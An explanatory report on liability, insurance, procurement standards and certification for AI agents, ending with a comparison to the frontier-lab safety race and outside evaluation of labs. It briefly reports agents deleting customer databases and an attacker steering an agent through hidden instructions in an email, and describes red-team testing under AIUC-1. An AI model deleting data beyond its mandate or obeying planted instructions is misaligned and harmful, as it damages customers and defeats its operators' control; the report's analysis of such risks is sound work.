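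- **Contracts can't remove the right to compensation.** A cap or disclaimer has no effect on what an injured person can claim.
- **Courts can order disclosure.** If a claim is plausible, the defendant must hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity can ease the burden of proof.** A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
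- **Updates count.** A manufacturer can't escape liability because the defect appeared after release if it came from an update, or from a missing safety update, under the manufacturer's control.
- **Another person's interference doesn't reduce the bill.** If an attacker exploits a defect with hidden instructions in an email, the vendor still owes the victim the full amount.

A rented model probably counts as a component, though courts will have to confirm this. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from either the vendor or the model provider. The provider has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design or instructions. Both have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and vendors may well use this defence when a model behaves strangely.

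A large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm if the software proves defective. This may help startups win business, but it also gives them less reason to prevent defects. The victim can still sue either company.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties and fines rather than compensation. It distinguishes developers of AI systems (providers) from the organisations that use them (deployers), as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. In the refund example, the vendor is the agent's provider, even though it rents the model, and the company is the deployer.

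The EU has postponed the Act's strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Hiring software like Workday's falls within a high-risk area, but an agent that only handles ordinary refunds probably doesn't.

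The amendments also give smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties. Providers and deployers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure it. Most of the Act's transparency rules kept their start date of August 2026.

The delay could affect compensation too. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Until the high-risk duties apply, an injured person can't rely on a breach of them and will need other evidence of a defect.

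### Where insurance stops

For years, insurers covered many AI losses by default because their policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" coverage to insurers' unintentional coverage of hacking losses 20 years ago, before they excluded those losses and began selling separate cyber policies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI to include any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so the exclusion would apply to an agent built on a language model. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*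 (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to cover for products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

Even without these exclusions, general liability insurance wouldn't normally pay for the mistaken refunds in the example, because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The vendor would instead claim on its professional liability policy, which covers failures in its work. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

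Cyber insurance has a different gap, because it usually pays after a security event, such as a break-in, and the refund agent used access the company had deliberately given it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording, not excluding AI. QBE, for instance, still covers an ordinary cyber incident that AI helped cause. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which publishes the exclusions, noted that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working correctly. The company might therefore be covered for the exposed data but not for the refunds.

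Erin Kenneally argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with evidence on AI risk, which gives Kenneally a commercial interest in that conclusion. Cyber insurers give a milder account. They and Kenneally could both be right, since the exclusions are mainly appearing in policies other than cyber insurance.

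Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance for specific AI risks, such as false output and models that perform worse than expected. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor has raised $10 million. If it kept all of it for claims and had no backing from larger insurers, it could pay for 16 losses like the one in the example.

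### Whether premiums reward safeguards

Insurance could make vendors safer if insurers charged careful ones less. Suppose a vendor has a 4% chance each year of causing a $600,000 loss. An insurer that pays out 60% of its premiums in claims would charge $40,000 a year. If better safeguards halved the risk and the insurer lowered the premium to match, the vendor would pay $20,000, so it would save money if the safeguards cost less than $20,000 a year.

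However, the insurer has to be able to tell careful vendors from careless ones. It would expect two claims a year from 100 careful vendors and four from 100 careless ones. It would need about six years of claims before the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain, and by then the vendors would have replaced their models many times. If the insurer charges everyone $30,000 in the meantime, a vendor saves nothing by being careful. The vendor may even take less care than it would without insurance, because the insurer now pays for its mistakes.

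Insurers could inspect the safeguards instead of waiting for claims, but they would need to know which ones work. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is roughly right, an insurer that gives discounts for strong passwords and encrypted files would be rewarding the wrong precautions. A later section covers certificates tied to insurance.

Shared models make agents even harder to insure. Fire insurers can cover many buildings because few burn at once. But when many vendors rent the same model, one bad update could cause losses at all of them. According to Soubra, the exclusions that insurers are discussing focus partly on such shared failures. Renting similar models may therefore weaken insurance as a restraint, as well as push firms to compete on autonomy.

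### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Liability may restrain vendors. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, litigation consultant Jorge Monroy warns that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Regulators may be equally unsympathetic. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

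In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. A vendor that took such care might owe nothing for the accidents that remained, even if it could afford to pay. It would then have a reason to test each agent properly, but not to consider those accidents when deciding how many tasks to automate.

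Small firms also have less to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $6 million of harm to outsiders, and a $30,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $60,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth buying. But a vendor worth $300,000 can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $3,000. Liability alone would justify the purchase only if the vendor were worth at least $3 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

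A startup's bank balance can understate how much its owners have to lose. If investors value a small vendor at $20 million because of its prospects, a ruinous lawsuit would destroy that value, so its owners have good reason to avoid one. The danger is greater at a startup about to run out of money. Its owners would lose little more if the agent caused a disaster, while a large new contract might save the firm, so they may accept a customer's demand to give the agent wider access that a healthier rival would refuse.

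Contract caps limit what a vendor owes each customer, but the total can still be large if the same mistake affects every customer. A vendor with 100 clients like the company in the example earns $11.9 million a year. If a faulty update leads each client to claim the full cap, the vendor owes a year's revenue. At the 25% gross margin common among fast-growing AI companies, that equals four years of gross profit.

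European law only partly protects victims when the vendor goes bankrupt. The directive allows countries to compensate them through special schemes but doesn't require it. If the model was also defective, victims can claim from the model provider, which can usually afford to pay. In the refund example, the subscribers might have the best chance of getting compensation from the company that deployed the agent.

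Compulsory insurance would address the small firm's incentives more directly. If the vendor worth $300,000 had to insure the full $6 million, its premium would have to cover $120,000 of expected harm a year. The safeguard would cut that harm by $60,000, so the vendor would buy it if the insurer offered cover and lowered the premium to reflect the safeguard. But few insurers yet have enough claims history to judge what such a safeguard is worth.

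## What business and government buyers require

A large customer can inspect a vendor's safeguards before signing a contract, without waiting for insurers to learn which ones prevent losses. But many companies designed their purchasing reviews for software that stores and displays data, so an agent can pass without anyone asking what it is allowed to do unsupervised.

### How a large company buys an agent

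Suppose a retailer with 5,000 employees wants an agent to answer customers, change orders and pay refunds. Its purchase might go through six stages:

| Stage | What the retailer examines | Does it cover permissions? | Does it cover autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Encryption, staff access, breach reporting | Partly, if it asks which systems the agent will reach | Rarely |
| Certificates | A SOC 2 report and any AI certificates | Only if the auditor looked at the agent's tools | Only if someone tested the agent itself |
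| Legal review | Liability caps, indemnities, use of data | Partly, through limits on how the vendor uses data | Partly, if the contract makes the retailer check the agent's work |
| Trial | Resolution rate, cost per case | Wider access improves the result | Fewer handoffs improve the result |
| Access settings | Consent screens, refund limits, approval rules | Yes | Yes |
| Renewal | Price, usage, complaints | Only if someone asks what has changed | Only if someone asks what has changed |

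The access settings determine how much the agent can do, but the retailer chooses them just before launch, after the security team has approved the product, the lawyers have agreed the contract and the customer-support department has announced a launch date. An administrator in that department probably picks the settings, and the department saves money when the agent asks for approval less often. The department can later raise the refund limit from $100 to $500 without anyone having to send the vendor a new questionnaire.

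The trial can favour the riskier product. Suppose the retailer gives two agents 2,000 cases each. One asks an employee before paying any refund and settles 62% of its cases alone, while the other never asks and settles 70%. The second agent settles 160 more cases, which saves $640 if each would have taken $4 of staff time. If 5% of those extra cases contain an error that costs $100, the errors cost $800, more than the saving. The retailer will see the higher resolution rate immediately, but it will find the eight errors only if someone checks the cases.

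By renewal, the vendor may have replaced the model several times, added tools or changed a default. A retailer that compares only price and usage with the previous year will miss these changes.

### Agents that arrive without a review

Individual teams can often skip the first three stages. A sales manager might start a free trial and use an ordinary employee login to connect an agent to company email through a consent screen. The security team can prevent this by blocking outside connections, but otherwise it may not know the agent exists.

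Vendors also add agents to software that a company already uses. The market-research firm IDC calls these "in-application agents", which the buyer "simply adopts". IDC's *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026) reports that they are among the fastest-growing types of agent, along with those that customers configure in a vendor's agent-building tool.

Suppose the retailer approved its help-desk software three years ago, when employees used it only to view and change order records. The vendor now adds an agent that can change the records itself. The old contract and connections may already allow this, in which case the product becomes more autonomous without the retailer granting new permission.

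Reviewing every such agent would take a lot of work, because the organisations in IDC's survey expected to go from 24 types of agent in March 2026 to 62 by 2027. In-application agents have one safety advantage, which is that they can follow access rules the customer has already set. If a support worker can't open payroll records, an agent working on their behalf shouldn't be able to either.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 check

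A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of how a company protects and runs its systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

Of the SOC 2 criteria, those for processing integrity come closest to covering whether an agent pays the right refunds. But only the security criteria are compulsory, so a vendor can leave the processing integrity criteria out. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that agent-specific risks fall outside SOC 2's scope.

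The AICPA has proposed changes that would narrow this gap. Under its October 2026 draft, auditors would consider AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. So for the next year, a buyer can't assume that a SOC 2 report covers these points.

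The quality of the reports also varies. The AICPA has issued guidance to help accountants spot problems when they review other firms' SOC 2 examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy. CertPro, a compliance company, reported that the AICPA planned to widen its oversight of these reviews from June 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an accredited body first reviews its documents and the design of its management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

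An ISO 42001 certificate can show that a vendor assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them regularly. A vendor with a good process will probably catch more mistakes, but the certificate doesn't give any particular agent's error rate. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA, a policy institute, that such standards "gave us structure" for managing risk and protecting data. Buyers can observe that benefit only indirectly, because it is internal to the vendor.

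### What AIUC-1 adds

In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and the rest dependent on what the agent does. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that is certified under the standard and helps write its requirements for voice agents.

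Certification has four steps:

1. The vendor and AIUC agree which agent to certify and identify missing safeguards.
2. The vendor fixes those gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live product with simulated misuse, looking for leaked data, invented answers and unsafe uses of tools.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Successful vendors also get a badge for their marketing and an audit report with pass rates by type of risk. The report is more useful to a buyer than the badge, because two certified agents may have very different pass rates.

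AIUC-1 covers an agent's permissions and autonomy. Fini, which sells support agents, says the vendor first defines which actions the agent may take and which data it accesses. The controls include limits on the agent's tools and rules for handing cases to a person. Testers try to make the agent break its rules.

Those rules may be too loose. A vendor could authorise its agent to pay any refund up to $5,000 without asking, and the agent might pass the test as long as it never paid more. Passing would show that the agent stays within its limits, but the buyer would still have to decide whether those limits are sensible.

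The three incidents described earlier would have called for different standards:

| Incident | Most relevant standard | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's stolen tokens | SOC 2, which examines how a company protects its systems | Tokens with more access than a sales chatbot needs |
| Replit's deleted database | AIUC-1, which tests for unauthorised actions | A database design outside the agreed scope |
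| PocketOS's deleted database | AIUC-1, for the coding agent's behaviour | A powerful Railway token in the customer's own files |

### Time, cost and the number of certified firms

Limebear estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, depending on which safeguards a vendor already has. Intercom's *AIUC-1 Certification* page for Fin and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* both give upper estimates of ten weeks. Reliable prices are harder to find. Limebear describes the schedule in detail but doesn't say what ElevenLabs paid.

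Public announcements name at least nine certified companies, including ElevenLabs and its customer Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May and also holds the other two credentials. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced its own in August and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as already certified. BlackLine, a finance-software company, joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

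ElevenLabs, Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine each advertised being the first in some category, such as voice AI or the Big Four accounting firms, to get the certificate. They evidently expect buyers to care about it, and few of their direct rivals had one. A certified company can still have a product that rarely asks for approval. Cursor is on the list, and it had made automated review the default for new users in May.

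### How much an AIUC-1 test can find

The number of tests differs greatly between products. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. KPMG's product went through more than 900 and showed no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reported.

Even 900 clean results can miss rare, expensive errors. If a fault appears once in every thousand ordinary cases, there is a 41% chance that 900 randomly chosen cases will all miss it. Four quarterly rounds of 900 new cases would reduce that chance to about 3%. AIUC's tests could be more likely than random cases to catch a fault because their designers look for weak points, but they could be less likely to catch one that appears only with a particular customer's data or settings.

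Zeltser identifies several ways a certificate could give buyers too much confidence. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify and could leave out its riskiest product or tools. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

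A larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. That reason would be weaker if other insurers carried most of the risk, because AIUC could then earn fees from lenient certificates while they paid the claims.

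Established organisations have begun to support the standard. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, began letting companies display their AIUC-1 status in its public registry of vendors. The Alliance also contributes to the standard, so its support isn't fully independent. In October the AICPA announced a joint AI assurance certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is still in a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027 (Journal of Accountancy). The AICPA has long overseen auditors, and it could address some of Zeltser's concerns if it applies the same discipline to the new scheme.

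### What the US government requires

Government buyers can turn some of these voluntary checks into conditions of sale. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It replaced a memo from the Biden administration and applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. It also covers older contracts when an agency renews or extends them (Federal Budget IQ).

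The memo binds agencies directly and vendors through their contracts. According to a summary of the main terms by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, vendors may not train public AI models on the government's non-public data. Contracts must also protect privacy and data ownership, reduce the risk of dependence on one supplier, and require disclosure of AI use. None of these terms limits what an agent may do without approval.

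Agencies consider autonomy when they decide how risky a purchase is. They must judge early on whether the system is likely to have a "high-impact" use, MeriTalk reported, meaning one that could significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to benefits. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires testing before deployment and human oversight for these uses. Agencies got 365 days to make existing high-impact systems acceptably safe or shut them down, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*.

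An agent that rejects benefit claims would probably count as high-impact, while one that reschedules visitors' appointments probably wouldn't. M-25-22 covers both for the whole life of the contract, including performance monitoring (Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). An agency therefore has more reason to notice a changed model or setting than the retailer had at renewal.

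M-25-22 has a gap much like the one in private purchasing. It excludes AI "embedded" in widely available commercial products that have substantial other uses, according to Thomson Reuters (2025). A separate help-desk agent would be covered, but one that a vendor adds to ordinary help-desk software might not be. National security systems are also exempt.

The gap could grow because OMB is pressing agencies to buy more commercial products. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* reports that over two-thirds of federal contract spending in the 2024 fiscal year went to non-commercial products and services. Products whose main purpose is AI would still fall under M-25-22, however they are sold.

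OMB has since added to these rules. *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles* (Edwards, 2026) describes contract terms for language models that the government buys. AI CERTs, a training company, identifies the memo as M-26-04, from December 2025, and gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to adopt its terms. The terms cover a model's output, including its truthfulness, and do little to control an agent's actions.

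The policy also aims to speed up adoption. When the White House (2025) announced the April memos, it promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and increase public trust. An agency under pressure to adopt AI quickly may interpret "high-impact" narrowly.

### Voluntary standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began work on agent standards in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines, support for shared protocols, and research on security and how agents identify themselves. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April.

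Identity standards could solve a problem in the PocketOS case, where Railway's system couldn't distinguish an AI agent from an engineer's script. If agents had to identify themselves, a platform could let an engineer delete a database immediately but delay the same request from an agent.

NIST's guidelines are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the resulting standards could influence purchasing requirements and financial supervision. Once an important customer writes a guideline into a contract, the vendor has to follow it.

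The United Kingdom has concentrated on the companies that assess AI. DSIT's policy paper *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to support a market of good independent assessors. It doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor, and the government that published it left office in 2026. Work on international rules is also at an early stage. In July 2026, the United Nations' digital agency set up a group to study how to keep agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

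### Whether buyers prefer autonomy or control

The most relevant evidence of what companies want is IDC's April 2026 survey of organisations with at least 500 employees, though it doesn't settle the question. IDC found that 74% had deployed an agent, 15% were running pilots and only 1% had no plans to use one.

IDC concludes that buyers prefer agents that already understand their data and respect their permissions over building an agent from scratch. Permissions may not be the reason for this preference. A company might choose a ready-made agent because it lacks the engineers to build one, and IDC itself cites the skills that custom agents require. The survey also counted agents, not spending, so it can't show that buyers pay more for stricter permissions.

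The finding is even weaker evidence about autonomy, because an agent can follow every access rule and still keep issuing refunds without asking for approval. IDC defines agents as autonomous, so its adoption figures don't separate products with limited autonomy from unsupervised ones.

IDC also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research on the software industry, and in the article it urges software vendors to supply agents and invites them to a webcast. The article gives the minimum size of the organisations in the April survey but not how many took part.

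The surveys by Felicis and NeuralTrust described earlier show that large companies have budgets for AI security and that many lack full controls. Neither shows which product a company would choose. A company may say in a survey that it wants strong controls and then buy the agent with the best resolution rate, particularly if a different department makes the purchase.

A better survey would ask buyers to choose between agents with the same price and accuracy, such as one that asks before paying large refunds and one that acts alone. Researchers could then vary the price to learn how much buyers would pay for each feature. They could also check vendors' records to see whether customers who asked for approval controls kept them on. Without such evidence, the certificates are a useful but indirect sign of demand, since companies wouldn't spend weeks earning them if they expected no customer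 to care.

### Can standards make safety pay?

A reliable measure of safety could be worth a lot to buyers. In the earlier pricing example, a company gained $1.21 a case from an agent with a 2% error rate and lost $1.49 a case from one with a 5% error rate. A company that could tell the two agents apart would reject the riskier one and would still gain from the safer one at any extra charge below $1.21 a case. The safer agent's vendor could therefore double its $0.99 fee and still win the contract.

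A certificate helps buyers identify careful vendors only if careless vendors often fail to get one. Suppose half of all vendors are careful and 95% of them pass. If 40% of careless vendors also pass, a certified vendor has a 70% chance of being careful. If 85% of careless vendors pass, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% for a vendor picked at random.

Certification can help customers even when most vendors pass, because vendors fix faults before the final audit. If it makes a careless vendor add a missing safeguard, customers benefit even though the certificate no longer separates good vendors from bad ones. But vendors may satisfy the auditor with documents instead. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and harm to society, and recommends looking at the tests behind them.

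Certification also favours large vendors, since much of the work costs the same for a firm of any size. Building on a certified platform can reduce the burden. ElevenLabs says its customers start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met. Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. But ElevenLabs sells the platform, so it has an interest in making certification look easy, and a small startup may find the process harder than Immobiliare.it, Italy's largest property site, did.

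Small businesses may benefit from large customers' demands without making any themselves. If a large customer persuades a vendor to fix an unsafe refund tool, everyone who uses the tool gets the fix. Customers on other plans don't benefit when the vendor offers the protection only on business plans. Anthropic, for example, initially kept auto mode optional for its Enterprise customers while making it the default for individuals. A shop with five employees is unlikely to send a questionnaire or read an audit report, and will probably keep the vendor's default settings.

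## How this contest differs from the one among frontier labs

A shop that keeps its vendor's default settings depends on safety decisions made by both the vendor and the lab that trained the vendor's model. Frontier labs also compete with one another, and researchers modelled how this might make them careless long before businesses could buy an AI agent.

### A race with one winner

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

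1. Each team has an ability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

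Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety level. If there are n teams and none knows how able it or anyone else is, they all choose:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the probability of disaster would rise by 0.01, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005 and cancel the gain.

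With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the loss from the same cut is only 0.002, and the teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2. Firms in Tsoy's model cut back for a related reason, since each sells less when it has more rivals.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability, e = 1 | Nobody knows any team's ability, e = 0.5 | Teams know their own ability, or everyone's, e = 1 |
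|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety. If every team's ability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind.

More teams usually increase the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than skimping on safety. For example, when µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

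These percentages depend on assumed values of µ and e, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI companies may instead race perpetually to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market late sometimes do better than the first. Labs have less reason to hurry if being first is worth little.

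### Why the usual incentives may not be enough

Other industries also reward speed without ending up with products that nobody dares to use. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use the example of drug companies. Their explanation is that markets, liability and regulation together make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They doubt that these three incentives are strong enough for AI:

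- **Markets.** Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy if a failure could be irreversible.
- **Liability.** Much of the harm may fall on outsiders or be too diffuse to trace to one company. A disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay.
- **Regulation.** Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, companies can move to another country, and rules may arrive too late.

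Application-layer firms have already faced all three problems, but labs may face a further one. If an AI advance suddenly put one lab years ahead, the lab might use that lead before customers and courts could respond. Askell and colleagues suggest that in such a case, precautions taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might work better than markets and liability.

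Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem in which labs might all prefer to be more careful, but each fears losing ground if it is careful alone. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

By that list, labs have one advantage over application-layer firms, which is that a catastrophe would hurt every lab, so they share an interest in preventing it. If a vendor's support agent deletes a customer's records, the vendor's rivals may gain that customer. Vendors are also too numerous to all know and trust one another. But a vendor has less to lose by being careful alone, because a missed contract won't usually decide the future of the industry.

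### The two contests compared

| | Frontier labs | Application-layer firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | Possibly a lead that no rival can close | Contracts, which rivals can win back at renewal |
| **Rivals** | A handful | Many, including some of the labs |
| **Entry** | Requires training a frontier model | Requires renting a model and building a product on it |
| **What they race for** | More capable models | Permission to act, along with price and quality |
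| **Worst plausible harm** | Worldwide and permanent | Usually limited to a vendor's customers, and often reversible |
| **Who bears it** | Everyone, including the labs | Mostly customers and the people they serve |
| **What buyers can see** | Published model tests, but little of the training | Prices and resolution rates, but seldom error rates |

Shared models look alarming if we apply Armstrong and colleagues' formula to application-layer firms. Firms that rent similar models differ little in ability, so µ is close to 0 and cutting corners on safety is the surest way to win. With ten firms, µ at 0.1 and e (the enmity between firms) at 1, safety falls to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

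But e is probably much lower for these firms, because a vendor that loses one contract can bid for the next, while a lab may believe that it has only one chance. If losing to a rival is 1% as bad for a firm as causing a disaster, the same ten firms choose total safety. This result is less reassuring if a vendor pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes, because losing a contract is then worse for it relative to causing a disaster.

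Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a harm catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but leaves people able to recover, and existential if humanity could never fully recover. By those standards, the harms at Replit, Drift and PocketOS were all local, although the Drift thefts were permanent.

The worst case in the labs' contest, human extinction, rests on argument rather than experience. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that many of the proposed scenarios depend on abilities that no AI has yet demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise. Railway could lengthen its deletion delay after one customer lost a database, but people can't wait for an extinction before taking precautions against it.

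### What the labs have promised

Most frontier labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities the labs test for and the safeguards each one would require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has described what these frameworks have in common.

Some frameworks let a lab adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might do so if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause.

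These clauses are defensible, because one lab's restraint may prevent little further harm if a dangerous system is already available. But they also tie a lab's safety level to that of its least careful rival, which is how the race to the bottom works in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A public announcement at least lets outsiders object, which they can't do when a small vendor quietly loosens a setting.

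Labs have also begun to let in outside assessors. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

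Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks. It gave up the right to block their reports but can demand redactions in certain categories, including customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

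The first large test of this arrangement came within weeks, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), head of the company's business in the UK and Ireland, said the main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. White refused to give the committee the missing evidence because it could speed up other developers, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

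Competition therefore limits what outsiders can check, even at a lab that invited them in. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities, which gives some support for secrecy. Yet rivals could already learn from the published conclusion how quickly Anthropic was moving. A legislator would have needed the redacted evidence to judge whether that conclusion was right.

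### When labs compete on openness

Rivalry can also push labs to accept more scrutiny. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so rivalry wasn't the only pressure on them.

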